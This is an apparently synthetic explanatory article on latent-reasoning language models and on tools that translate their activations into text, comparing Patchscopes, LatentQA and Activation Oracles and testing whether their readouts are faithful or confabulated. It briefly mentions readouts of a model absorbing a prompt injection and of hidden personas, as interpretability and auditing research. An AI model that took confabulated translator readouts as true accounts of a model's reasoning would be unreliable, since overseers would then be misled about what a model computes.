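# Translating latent reasoning into natural language: faithful and invented readouts

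## Latent reasoning states and the models that translate them

A language model computes with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. It splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and turns a vector from the last layer back into a token. In latent reasoning, the model carries its intermediate steps forward as vectors and produces words only when it reaches the answer, so it leaves no written record of those steps. To find out what the model was doing, researchers take an activation, which is the vector the model computes at one layer and one token position, and convert it into text.

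Some converters consist of a single matrix multiplication. Others are language models that take an activation from the target model (the model under study) and write sentences about it. Their text is much easier to read, but a language model trained on many maths problems can write a sensible intermediate step for almost any of them, even when the activation does not contain that step.

### Written steps and hidden ones

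Most reasoning models use chain-of-thought. They write out intermediate steps, and each token becomes part of the input for the next one. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) gives an example from a set of school arithmetic problems. Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and the problem asks how long she spends on 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The reference solution has the steps 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. When a model writes these out, anyone can check them line by line.

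Reasoning in text limits how much information passes from one step to the next. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, call it wasteful to reduce a large internal computation to a single token at each step. Their model has 5,280 numbers in its hidden state and a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so the choice of one token passes on at most 16 bits. Later positions can also attend to earlier activations, so the token is not the only route. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, add that most tokens in a reasoning chain only keep the prose fluent, while a few require difficult planning.

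Reasoning in vectors avoids the bottleneck, but people can't read the vectors directly. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *The Latent Space* that the individual dimensions of such a vector don't correspond straightforwardly to features a human would recognise. A written chain-of-thought can itself misreport how a model reached its answer, but it gives people something to check, whereas they can't check latent reasoning unless somebody builds a tool to translate it.

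### Coconut: a hidden state in place of a word

Hao and colleagues named their method Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". An ordinary model multiplies its last hidden state at position t, hₜ, by the output matrix W and computes softmax(Whₜ), which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It then picks a token and feeds that token's input vector in at the next position. Coconut instead feeds in hₜ itself, called a continuous thought.

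One special token switches the model into latent mode and another switches it back. If the token that starts latent mode is at position i, the inputs up to a later position t are e(x₁), …, e(xᵢ), hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁, …, hₜ₋₁, where e(x) is the ordinary input vector of token x. The experimenters fix the number of thoughts in advance. They also tried using a small classifier to determine when to stop, which worked about as well.

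Training starts with problems that have written solutions and gradually replaces the written steps with continuous thoughts. At stage k, Hao and colleagues replace the first k steps with k × c thoughts. For GSM8k, a standard set of grade-school maths problems, they used c = 2 and three such stages, then a final stage that removes any remaining text before the answer, leaving six thoughts. The training loss covers only the remaining text, and the gradient flows back through the thoughts.

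The training stages matter a great deal. With GPT-2 as the base model, Coconut answered 34.1% of GSM8k problems correctly, but only 14.4% when Hao and colleagues skipped the stages and trained on the final format directly. GPT-2 scored 42.9% with written steps and 16.5% when trained to answer without intermediate reasoning. On ProsQA, a set of puzzles about chains of category membership, Coconut scored 97.0%, against 77.5% for written reasoning, though later experiments cast doubt on whether the latent thoughts caused the improvement.

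Researchers disagree about what Coconut's training encourages a thought to contain. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, write that Coconut's loss encourages the thoughts to behave like the tokens they replaced. Hao and colleagues write that it encourages a thought only to help predict what comes next, not to compress the deleted step. Hao and colleagues are right about the loss itself, because no term in it compares a thought with the deleted text. But the next written step often needs the result of the deleted step, so a thought that carries that result, such as "30", will tend to lower the loss. Some resemblance between a thought and the deleted step is therefore likely but not guaranteed. Anyone who trains a translator to output the deleted step is assuming a correspondence that Coconut's training did not impose.

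### CODI: a teacher with written steps

Shen and colleagues replaced the stages with self-distillation, in which one network is trained as both teacher and student. Given a question, the teacher learns to write the reference steps and the answer, while the student produces six continuous thoughts and learns to give the answer. A small two-layer network transforms each thought before it returns to the main network as input.

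The link between the two roles is a single token. Both end with the words "The answer is:", and Shen and colleagues push the student's activations at the colon towards the teacher's, at every layer, by penalising the average absolute difference. The full loss is a weighted sum:

L = α · L(teacher) + β · L(student) + γ · L(alignment)

The alignment term blocks gradients to the teacher's side, so only the student moves towards the teacher. The training data also leave out the last written step. Otherwise the teacher could copy the result from that step straight to the colon, and its activation there would reflect the copying more than the reasoning. With the full method, GPT-2 scored 43.7% on GSM8k, compared with 44.1% with written steps. The gap was wider for a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 55.6% with the method and 61.6% with written steps. For GPT-2, keeping the last step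 in the training data lowered accuracy to 31.7%, and dropping the alignment term lowered it to 24.5%.

CODI gives its six latent thoughts no target to imitate and instead applies supervision at the colon after them. The thoughts are still fairly readable, and one ablation suggests why. When Shen and colleagues used a separate, already trained network as the teacher, so that the student never learned to write steps itself, accuracy dropped to 27.1% and the thoughts no longer decoded into anything meaningful. Adding the writing task back raised accuracy to 42.2%. The thoughts may therefore be readable largely because the same weights also learned to write out arithmetic. A latent-reasoning model without that training may not have readable thoughts.

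These models are small. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tests both Coconut and CODI on models up to Qwen3-4B, which has four billion parameters and is still much smaller than a commercial system.

### Recurrent depth: the same layers again and again

A recurrent-depth model does its extra computation before each token by running the same block of layers repeatedly, rather than by adding continuous thoughts between the question and the answer. Huginn, the model Geiping and colleagues trained, has three parts. A "prelude" of two layers turns the input x into vectors e = P(x). A core block of four layers starts from random noise s₀ and refines it for r rounds, with sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁). A "coda" of two layers turns the final state into probabilities for the next token. With r = 32, the eight actual layers unroll into 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The core receives e again in every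 round because otherwise the result would depend only on the starting noise.

During training, Geiping and colleagues drew the number of rounds at random for each batch, with a mean of about 32, so that the model would work at many depths. They used no special reasoning demonstrations, so the states don't replace deleted reasoning steps as they do in Coconut and CODI. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a related family called Ouro, which repeats the whole layer stack up to four times. Ouro computes a next-token loss after every loop, and a learned gate determines when to stop. Looping saves written tokens, but *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that each loop requires another full pass through the shared block, and that with the standard way of caching past activations, memory grows in proportion to the number of loops.

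For many tokens, Huginn's state settles quickly to a fixed point. For the "3" in a problem about a 3-egg omelette, the state moved in an orbit, and for some other tokens it drifted steadily in one direction. Geiping and colleagues suggest that orbits could help with arithmetic and that the drift could count rounds. These are guesses about what the geometry is for. Nobody can read "multiply by three" from an orbit, and there is no reason why round 7 should correspond to a step that a person would write down.

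### The logit lens and the trained translator

The simplest readout, the logit lens, uses the model's own output matrix W. It takes a hidden state h, computes Wh, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. At an intermediate layer, this shows which token the model would predict if it stopped there. The method assumes that the state already has the format the output layer expects. In their survey of interpretability methods, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider this assumption the method's main weakness. A variant, the tuned lens, first applies a learned correction for each layer. This helps with the format, but the correction is trained to make the readout resemble the model's final prediction, which can hide the intermediate steps.

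Continuous thoughts come from the last layer, so the mismatch should be milder for them. Still, Hao and colleagues note that Coconut has no defined next-token prediction in latent mode, so computing softmax(Wh) for a thought serves only as a probe. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied this probe to Coconut on GPT-2 for the Carmen problem, the top-scoring tokens included 30, 40 and 70, in that order, with fillers such as "###" in between. This result is encouraging, but the readout gives only the numbers, and the reader has to infer the multiplications.

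A trained translator answers questions about an activation in full sentences. Researchers typically run the target model on some text, save an activation, and pair it with a question about that activation and a suitable answer. They then fine-tune a language model on many such triples, inserting the saved activation among the model's own internal vectors. Given a new activation and the question "What has the model worked out so far?", the translator might answer, "It has multiplied 10 by 3 to get the 30 minutes spent on crosswords, and will add this to the sudoku time." Unlike the lens, which uses only a matrix, the translator can do arithmetic and has learned how word problems usually go, so it could guess parts of this answer without reading them from the activation.

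### What a readout claims

That sentence about the crosswords contains three claims, each stronger than the last. The first, presence, is that the number 30 can be recovered from the activation. The second, use, is that the model uses that 30 to reach 70, so a suitable change to the vector would change the answer. The third, description, is that the 30 came from multiplying 10 by 3 and that the model will add it to the sudoku time.

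Barez and colleagues note that an activation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, so finding information in an activation does not show that the model uses it. Testing for use requires a state intervention, a direct change to the vector to see how it affects the output. For latent-reasoning models, Dilgren and Wiegreffe add that researchers should check that the model needs its latent steps for the task at all before attempting any reading. Even if the model does use a 30, that value may play a different role from the one the sentence describes. It could be a rough estimate that a later layer corrects, or one of several candidates.

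The usual terms for judging an explanation come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. A faithful readout makes true claims about the state and the part it plays in producing the answer. A confabulated readout is fluent text whose content comes from the translator and is not in the state it is supposed to describe. Confabulated readouts are hard to spot because they are usually plausible.

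Jacovi and Goldberg discuss systems closely related to today's translators, in which an extra component learns from example explanations to write a justification for a model's decision. They conclude that these systems mainly produce plausible explanations, with no guarantee of faithfulness. They also warn against using human judgement or human-provided reference answers to score faithfulness, because both depend on people's views of what the model should have done.

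Much of the evidence on latent reasoning goes against the second warning. Shen and colleagues projected CODI's thoughts onto the vocabulary and checked whether the top five tokens contained the intermediate results from the gold trace, the reference solution supplied with the problem. Among correctly answered problems, the match rate was 97.1% for problems with one step, 83.9% for two and 75.0% for three. On a strict reading of Jacovi and Goldberg, this measures only plausibility. That seems too harsh for a lens, which has very little capacity to work out a missing intermediate result itself. A high match rate is therefore decent evidence that the results are present in the thoughts, though it doesn't show whether the model uses them. The same score from a trained translator would be much weaker evidence, because the translator might have worked out the results itself.

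Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg expected no method to be strictly faithful everywhere, and instead called for measures of how faithful a method is on a given task or kind of input. Six years later, there is still no agreed measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so their results can vary across tasks and models.

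### Where the words come from

Take the translator's sentence again and ask how the word "30" got into it. There are four possibilities:

- The state contains the result 30, and the translator read it.
- The state contains traces of the input text (10 minutes, 3 crosswords). The translator recovered those and did the multiplication itself.
- The translator knows how such problems go, and "30" is a common number in them.
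- The question gave it away, for instance by asking "Has the model computed the 30 minutes yet?"

All four can produce the same sentence, word for word. Bayes' rule helps to sort them out:

p(text | state, question) ∝ p(text | question) × p(state | text, question)

The left side is the probability that the translator writes a given text when it has both the state and the question. The first factor on the right is the translator's prior, the probability that it would write that text from its training and the question alone, without the state. The second factor is the evidence, which measures how well the state fits that text compared with the alternatives.

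Suppose the text either asserts a certain step or denies it, and the prior probability of asserting it is 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If the state has no bearing on the step, the odds don't change, and the translator asserts the step with probability 0.9. If the state favours "step absent" by 3 to 1, the odds become 9 to 3, and the probability is still 0.75. The probability falls below one half only when the state favours "step absent" by more than 9 to 1.

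Those figures assume that the translator samples its output in proportion to the probabilities. If it instead always writes the most probable version, as language models often do in evaluations, it asserts the step every time until the evidence against it passes 9 to 1. Below that threshold, a reader sees the same confident sentence on every run, with no hint that the state contained evidence against the step.

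The bias also makes the translator likely to omit unusual steps. If an unusual step has a prior of 0.01 and the state favours it by a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1, its probability rises only to about 0.03, so it will almost never appear in the readout. Yet unusual steps are a large part of the reason to read a model's hidden reasoning. Relying on the prior can also inflate accuracy scores. If 90% of the test problems involve the expected step, a translator that ignores the activation and always asserts the step will be right 90% of the time.

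Even a translator that follows Bayes' rule perfectly, as in the example, will write down steps that the state is evidence against if those steps are common enough. Real translators may not weigh evidence as precisely as the formula does. A badly trained one may treat every state as uninformative and rely only on the prior.

Comparing a readout with the prior reveals contributions from the translator's knowledge and from the question, because both are present without the state. It does not reveal contributions from recovered input text. A state that encodes "10 minutes" and "3 crosswords" makes "10 × 3 = 30" more likely, so the formula counts the recovered text as evidence from the state. Barez and colleagues describe this shortcut, in which a translator reconstructs the target model's input and infers an explanation from it, and they report that recent studies found it to be severe and widespread.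 The shortcut cannot provide privileged information, which nobody could get from the input text alone. A translator that recovers the 10 and the 3 and multiplies them will be right about Carmen's crosswords, but it would write the same sentence about a target model that had never done the multiplication.

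## Patchscopes and LatentQA: whose knowledge is in the readout

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of translator for this shortcut. In the first, a researcher inserts an activation into a prompt, and a copy of the target model, with no further training, continues the prompt. In the second, the researcher first fine-tunes the copy to answer questions about activations. Both methods had done well in their inventors' tests, and much of the disagreement is about what those tests measured.

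### An untrained copy continues the prompt

A language model turns its own vectors into text. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses that ability on a vector taken from a different run. Suppose the model has read a passage that mentions the United States. A researcher saves the activation at the word "States", then runs the model again on a new prompt, "The largest city in x", replacing the activation at x with the saved one. The readout is the model's continuation, which might be "New York City". The second run receives the saved vector but not the passage.

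In symbols, the method takes an activation h from some layer of the target model and puts it at position i* and layer ℓ* of the second run:

h̄(i*, ℓ*) ← f(h)

The function f is usually the identity, which leaves the vector unchanged. If the second run uses a different model, f is a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) from one model's vectors to the other's. The logit lens is the special case in which ℓ* is the last layer, so only the output matrix acts on the vector afterwards.

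*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) inserts activations in much the same way and relies on a model's ability to answer questions about a passage. The paper reports readouts that revealed a model's internal reasoning as it made ethical decisions, absorbed a prompt injection (an instruction planted in its input) and recalled harmful knowledge.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared Patchscopes with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. They tested both on GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, using twelve sets of factual and commonsense questions. Patchscopes was significantly more accurate on six sets and significantly less accurate on one. Some gaps were large, as on questions about a company's chief executive, where Patchscopes was right 47.8% of the time and the probe 5.0%.

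That gap is weaker evidence about the activations than it looks. The probe could only choose among answers in its training examples, so it could not name an executive who wasn't in them, and half of the question sets had fewer than 40 examples. The copy of GPT-J could already name the executives of many companies, and only had to recover the company's name from the activation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also kept only questions that GPT-J answered correctly when given them as text, so a copy given the subject's name as text would have scored close to 100%.

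They acknowledge that the layers after the insertion can add information, so a correct readout doesn't guarantee that the activation stored all of it. The method does guarantee that no information from the original passage reaches the readout except through that activation.

In its best-known example, Patchscopes took the activation at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" from successive layers of Vicuna, a chat model with 13 billion parameters, and inserted it into a second run that generated a description. With activations from layers 1 and 2, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. With layer 4 it described a title held by female sovereigns and consorts, and with layer 6 it described Diana herself, including her dates and humanitarian work. This is decent evidence that the model assembles the name over several layers, starting from "Wales". But the layer-6 activation only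 has to identify Diana, because the model could have supplied the dates and humanitarian work from its own memory during the second run.

The same ambiguity affects their result with two sizes of model. When they inserted activations from the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna into the 13-billion-parameter version, the descriptions generally matched Wikipedia better. Ghandeharioun and colleagues count this as a gain in expressiveness. But a larger model also stores more facts about the people in Wikipedia, and correct facts raise a score based on Wikipedia no matter which model supplied them.

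### A translator trained on questions and answers

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) argue that untrained copies are brittle because a model's internal activations don't look like the vectors it normally receives as input. They call the task of answering open-ended questions about activations LatentQA, and their training method Latent Interpretation Tuning. The method fine-tunes a copy of the target model to serve as the translator. This translator receives the activations of a whole stretch of text, whereas Patchscopes inserts only one activation. Pan and colleagues read the activations from layer 15 of the target model and write them into the translator's first layer, which gives the translator as many layers as possible to process them.

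Such training needs correct answers, but nobody has a list of true descriptions of activations. Pan and colleagues work around this by putting an instruction before an ordinary question, as in "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" They save the target model's activations and pair them with a question such as "How will the assistant speak?" and the answer "Like a pirate". OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the instructions, then a dialogue for each, then questions and answers about the dialogue. Of the resulting 16,732 examples, 4,670 gave the model a goal, 3,359 gave it a persona and 8,703 gave it information to use.

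No step in this process checks the answers against the activations. The answer "Like a pirate" comes from the instruction, and it is true of the target model's state only if the model followed that instruction. Pan and colleagues found that it didn't always do so, so they worded the instructions more forcefully and had a more capable model write some of the dialogues. The second remedy makes the text match the answer, but the target model is then processing words it might not have written. The conference abstract of *LatentQA* reasonably calls the data "pseudo-labeled".

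Pan and colleagues also saw that the translator could recover a word such as "pirate" directly from that word's activations. In some training examples, they therefore withheld the activations of the instruction and supplied only those of "What color is the sky?", which still carry traces of the instruction because later tokens attend to earlier ones. This blocks the easiest form of copying, but the training still largely rewards recovering an instruction from the target model's input.

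LatentQA mainly tested its translator on hidden personas. The target model, Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, was told to pretend to be a famous person or character, and the translator had to name the persona from the activations of the user's messages alone. GPT-4 did the same task by reading the full dialogue, including the target model's replies. The translator beat GPT-4 by 18.7 percentage points on a hard list of only scientists and by 2.7 points on an easier list. It beat SelfIE by more than 75 points on both. In one case, the target model was playing Claude Shannon but its replies fitted Alan Turing equally well, and only the translator could tell which of the two it was playing.

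Pan and colleagues present that case as information that cannot be determined from the inputs. This is true of the inputs GPT-4 saw, but the target model's instructions contained the name "Claude Shannon", and the experimenters withheld that text from GPT-4. Recovering such text would help an auditor who can't see a system's instructions, but it doesn't show that the translator can report anything about the target model beyond what the model has read.

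*LatentQA* also reports a gain on factual questions like those in the Patchscopes tests, averaging 38.2 points over earlier translators and 32.2 over linear probes. The paper also describes using the translator in reverse, by adjusting the target model's weights until the translator would give a chosen answer about the model's activations. The model's behaviour changed to match, for instance by becoming less prone to stereotypes. This is good evidence that the translator responds to features of the activations that affect the target model's behaviour, but it doesn't show whether any particular sentence the translator writes is true. *Activation Oracles* (2025), which introduces a more general translator of this type, criticises earlier work for narrow training and evaluation.

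### The same questions without the activations

If a translator reports privileged information, a model that sees only the input text should do worse than the translator. Li and colleagues tested this on six of the factual question sets from the earlier work, using Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B. In every run, the translator was a copy of the target model. The baseline was another copy, with no extra training, that received only the input text and the question.

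All the methods had up to 20 tokens in which to produce the right answer. Patchscopes had an extra advantage. Following earlier practice, Li and colleagues inserted each activation into every layer of the translator in turn and counted the question as correct if any of the resulting outputs contained the answer. The scores are the share of correct answers, averaged over the first 15 layers of the target model:

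| Question (Llama 3) | LatentQA | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| **Average, Llama 3** | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
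| **Average, Ministral** | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

On average, the translators did no better with access to the activations than a baseline that only read the text. LatentQA significantly outperformed this baseline on the two athlete questions with Llama 3, but with Ministral the baseline led on athletes' sports, 0.83 to 0.78. A small lead for LatentQA could also come from its training to answer briefly, since an ordinary chat model may use up its 20 tokens before it gives the answer.

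Neither translator was given the input text, and the question doesn't mention the country, so a LatentQA translator that names the right currency 79% of the time must be getting at least the country from the activations. But the test can't show whether it gets the currency from them too. Both models have learned that Japan's currency is the yen. A translator that writes "yen" may have read that fact from the target model's activations, or it may have read only "Japan" and supplied the currency from its own training. A benchmark that a model can solve from the input text gives the same score in either case. Li and colleagues say such a benchmark can only diagnose whether information about the input has been lost.

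The Patchscopes figures also call for some caution. The Llama 3 average rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when Li and colleagues ran the same evaluation one item at a time rather than in parallel on separate processors. The higher score is still below the text-only baseline, but a score that changes this much with how the evaluation is run makes the method awkward to use for measurement.

The LatentQA figures don't seem to come from a poor reimplementation. Li and colleagues reused the published code with its default settings and got results consistent with the original paper. They also thank Ghandeharioun and Pan for conversations about the work.

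### Rebuilding the input from the activations

The shortcut is possible only if the activations contain enough of the input text for a translator to work from. Li and colleagues checked this by training separate models, called inverters, to reconstruct the input from activations at layer 15. They trained the inverters on 8.8 million passages from a web-search dataset, then applied them to the factual questions, which the inverters had never seen.

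When an inverter received the activations of every token, as LatentQA does, it rebuilt the text almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap between two texts. With only the single activation that Patchscopes uses, the best inverter scored 13. It tended to get the structure of a sentence right and the details wrong. For example, it changed "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" to a move to the Emirates Stadium in 2005.

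Li and colleagues then gave the rebuilt text and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama 3, which had no access to the activations. With text rebuilt from all the activations, it scored 0.82 on currencies, 0.59 on foods, 0.58 on positions, 0.76 on sports, 0.68 on products and 0.42 on constellations. These scores average 0.64, the same as LatentQA. So recovering the text and then answering from general knowledge can match LatentQA's average score on this benchmark.

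With a single activation, the best inverter's text led to higher scores than Patchscopes on currencies, foods and products, but lower scores on the other three question sets, including constellations (0.05 against 0.28). However, Patchscopes had many attempts per question. When Li and colleagues restricted it to one attempt from layer 15, its scores fell to between 0.06 and 0.16, and the inverter's text did better on five of the six question sets.

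This shows that the shortcut would work, but a LatentQA translator may not use it, since another method could give the same score. One of the printed examples looks a lot like the shortcut. The target model had read a fragment about "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin". When asked for the official currency, the translator answered that it was the New Zealand fifty-cent coin. When asked for the monetary unit, it answered with the New Zealand dollar. The first answer is factually wrong and repeats the input almost exactly.

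### A translator from another model family

If the translator is a copy of the target model, both have learned the same facts, so we can't tell which of them supplied a correct answer. One solution is to use a translator from a different model family. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had only tried models of different sizes within one family, but Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read the activations of Llama 3.

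LatentQA's score fell from 0.79 to 0.00 on currencies and from 0.84 to 0.20 on athletes' sports. It scored no higher than 0.08 on any of the other four question sets. Patchscopes, restricted here to one layer, never scored above 0.22 with either translator.

The Ministral translator gave fairly sensible answers to questions similar to those in its training data, so it had learned something about Llama 3's activations. Its answers to the factual questions were fluent but did not match the source text. Given activations from a fragment about paella and the Balearic Islands, it answered that the dish came from Japan. For a fragment about a battalion that gave up the village of Pho Lai, it said that "the new species of butterfly" came from Australia. Both answers were confabulated, and a reader without the original text would have no reason to doubt them.

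Li and colleagues acknowledge that better training might make translation between model families work. For now, the failure rules out the clean way of separating the two models' knowledge.

### When the target and the translator know different facts

They therefore gave the target model knowledge that the translator lacked. They invented 72 people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. For each person they had language models write 250 biographies and 250 interviews, about 36,000 texts in all, and they fine-tuned the target model on these. They never gave the translator these texts, so any fact that appeared only in them could reach its answer only through the activations.

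There were three versions of the data, each used to train a separate target model:

- In the matching version, the facts fit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan, eats biryani and follows cricket.
- In the shuffled version, the names stay the same and the facts are dealt out at random. Mohammad Aziz now comes from France, eats Argentine barbecue and prefers skiing.
- In the fantasy version, everything is made up. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

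To test a translator, Li and colleagues gave the target model the sentence "My name is Mohammad Aziz", saved its activations and had the translator complete a phrase such as "The country of origin for x". The text-only baseline saw the sentence itself. With Llama 3 in both roles, the scores were:

| Facts the target learned | Method | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
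| Matching | Text only | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Matching | Patchscopes | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Matching | LatentQA | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled | Text only | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Shuffled | Patchscopes | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Shuffled | LatentQA | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
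| Fantasy | All three | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LatentQA scored well only when the facts fitted the names, so the matching version alone would give a misleading impression of how well it works. In that version, it named the right country 72% of the time for people who don't exist, twice as often as the text-only baseline. Its score fell to 3% when the facts no longer fitted the names. On Ministral, it fell from 100% to 1%.

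The scores of 0.24 and 0.27 for Patchscopes on shuffled sports and games look like an exception. Li and colleagues suspected that the scores were this high because Patchscopes had many attempts at each question and there are a limited number of popular sports. They had an ordinary Llama 3 answer each question from the text the same number of times, again counting a question as correct if any answer was right. It scored 0.19 on both sports and games without access to the activations.

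The most telling comparison concerns what the translator wrote when it was wrong. Li and colleagues took the target model that had learned the shuffled facts and graded the LatentQA readouts a second time, against the matching facts:

| LatentQA readouts graded against | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled facts, which the target had learned | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
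| Matching facts, which it had not | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

So for a model that had learned that Mohammad Aziz was French, the translator went on saying Pakistan. It gave the country that anyone would guess from the name, 94% of the time. This is what a translator relying on its prior would do. (Oddly, 0.94 is higher than the 0.72 it scored on the target that really had learned the matching facts, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight.)

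There are two ways to defend the translator. First, the taught facts may not have been in the activations. The target model doesn't need to retrieve Zephyrball to process the sentence "My name is Gravos Brixuna", and it may retrieve the sport only when prompted for it. When Li and colleagues prompted the fantasy target for its facts, it recalled them with accuracy between 0.50 and 0.92, depending on the attribute. This shows that the facts were in the model's weights, but they may still have been absent from the activations at layer 15. In a later variant with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a linear probe on those activations scored between 0.18 and 0.38, which suggests a faint signal at best. A translator that reports nothing about Zephyrball may therefore be describing the activations correctly.

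The second defence applies to the shuffled facts. The target model started out as an ordinary Llama 3, which associates the name Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan. Fine-tuning may have trained it to output "France" while leaving the old association in its middle layers, and the experiment can't rule this out. In that case, "Pakistan" was in the activation and the translator decoded it correctly, even though the target model wouldn't have given that answer.

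Neither defence works for the last experiment, which reverses the roles. Li and colleagues trained the translator on the fantasy facts and left the target model as an ordinary Llama 3 that had never seen them. A faithful readout would contain none of the facts, so it should score zero. LatentQA scored between 0.12 and 0.45 across the six attributes, and Patchscopes between 0.24 and 0.50. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses from the small set the translator had learned, but none could have come from the target model's state.

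They had also tried teaching the fantasy facts to both models, holding back some of the people from the translator. The zero scores disappeared, and on the people held back, LatentQA scored between 0.15 and 0.33 and Patchscopes between 0.18 and 0.47. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that a translator may need to share the target model's knowledge before it can describe it. Scores were just as high with a target that had not been taught the facts, which leaves little support for the more charitable reading that the translator had to learn the word "Zephyrball" before it could write it, and could then read a little from the activations.

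### A name that was not in the input

One experiment in the appendix did extract information from the activations that wasn't in the text. Li and colleagues described one of the invented people by country, hobby and favourite things, and ended with "Their name is". The name wasn't in the input, so the target model had to supply it. They then used Patchscopes to ask for the name, with a translator that had learned the matching facts, so it couldn't identify the person from the shuffled ones.

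When the target model had learned the shuffled facts, the readout contained part of the correct name in up to 14% of cases, but never the full name. The highest rates all came from the target's later layers. When the target model hadn't learned the facts, the readout never contained any part of the name. Nobody could get the name from the input text alone, so the readout contained a small amount of privileged information.

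Li and colleagues play down this result, with good reason. The prompt stopped just where the target model would write the first name, and the translator shares most of its parameters with the target model. Continuing from a late layer in the translator is therefore close to letting the target model complete the prompt. The logit lens would also recover the name, with less room for invention. When they removed the words "Their name is", the score was zero.

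All of this comes from models with eight billion parameters and mostly from questions with one-word answers. Li and colleagues still think translators are promising, and they suggest a better test. Researchers could collect inputs that the target model and the translator answer differently when each works alone. If the translator switches to the target model's answer when given the target model's activations, it is probably reading them.

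That test is easy to set up for facts about invented people but harder for reasoning, because arithmetic facts can't be shuffled and any useful translator can already compute that 10 × 3 is 30. Problems where the target model gets an intermediate result wrong would make better tests. If the translator outputs the same wrong number, that number probably came from the state, since the translator's own knowledge would have produced the right one.

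## Activation Oracles: when the question suggests the answer

Pan and colleagues trained their translator mostly on questions about instructions the target model had received. In *Activation Oracles* (December 2025, later at the machine-learning conference ICML), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues set out to build a translator that could answer any question about any activation. They call it an activation oracle. Because users can ask it anything, they can also ask questions that give away the answer, and much of the later work on oracles examines how often that happens.

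### A wider mix of training tasks

The training set has about a million examples. Some 64,000 come from Pan and colleagues' data, and another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions about a text. For example, the target model reads "The city of Paris is in Italy". The oracle receives activations from near the end of that sentence, along with the question "Is this statement true?", and learns to answer "No". Karvonen and colleagues kept the numbers of "yes" and "no" answers roughly equal so that an oracle couldn't do well by always giving the same one.

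The remaining 600,000 examples can come from any text and need no labels, because the text itself supplies the right answer. The oracle receives one or more activations from a web page or a chat and learns to write the tokens that came just before or just after them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) calls the backward-looking version PastLens. PastLens rewards the oracle for reconstructing the target model's input, which is the first half of the shortcut that Li and colleagues described. The forward-looking version has a similar weakness. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) points out that predicting how a web page continues mostly takes knowledge of the page so far, and little knowledge of the model's reasoning.

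The oracle itself is a copy of the target model with a small set of extra trainable weights. Its prompt gives the layer the activations came from, then a row of placeholder tokens, then the question. After the oracle's second layer, Karvonen and colleagues add each activation v to the oracle's own state h at one of the placeholders:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Dividing the activation v by its length ‖v‖ leaves only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives it the same length as the oracle's own state h. Activation Oracles adds the activation to h because replacing h with it, as Pan and colleagues do, made the states at those positions grow by a factor of about 100,000 during training. A side effect of this rescaling is that a meaningless vector reaches the oracle at the same strength as an informative one.

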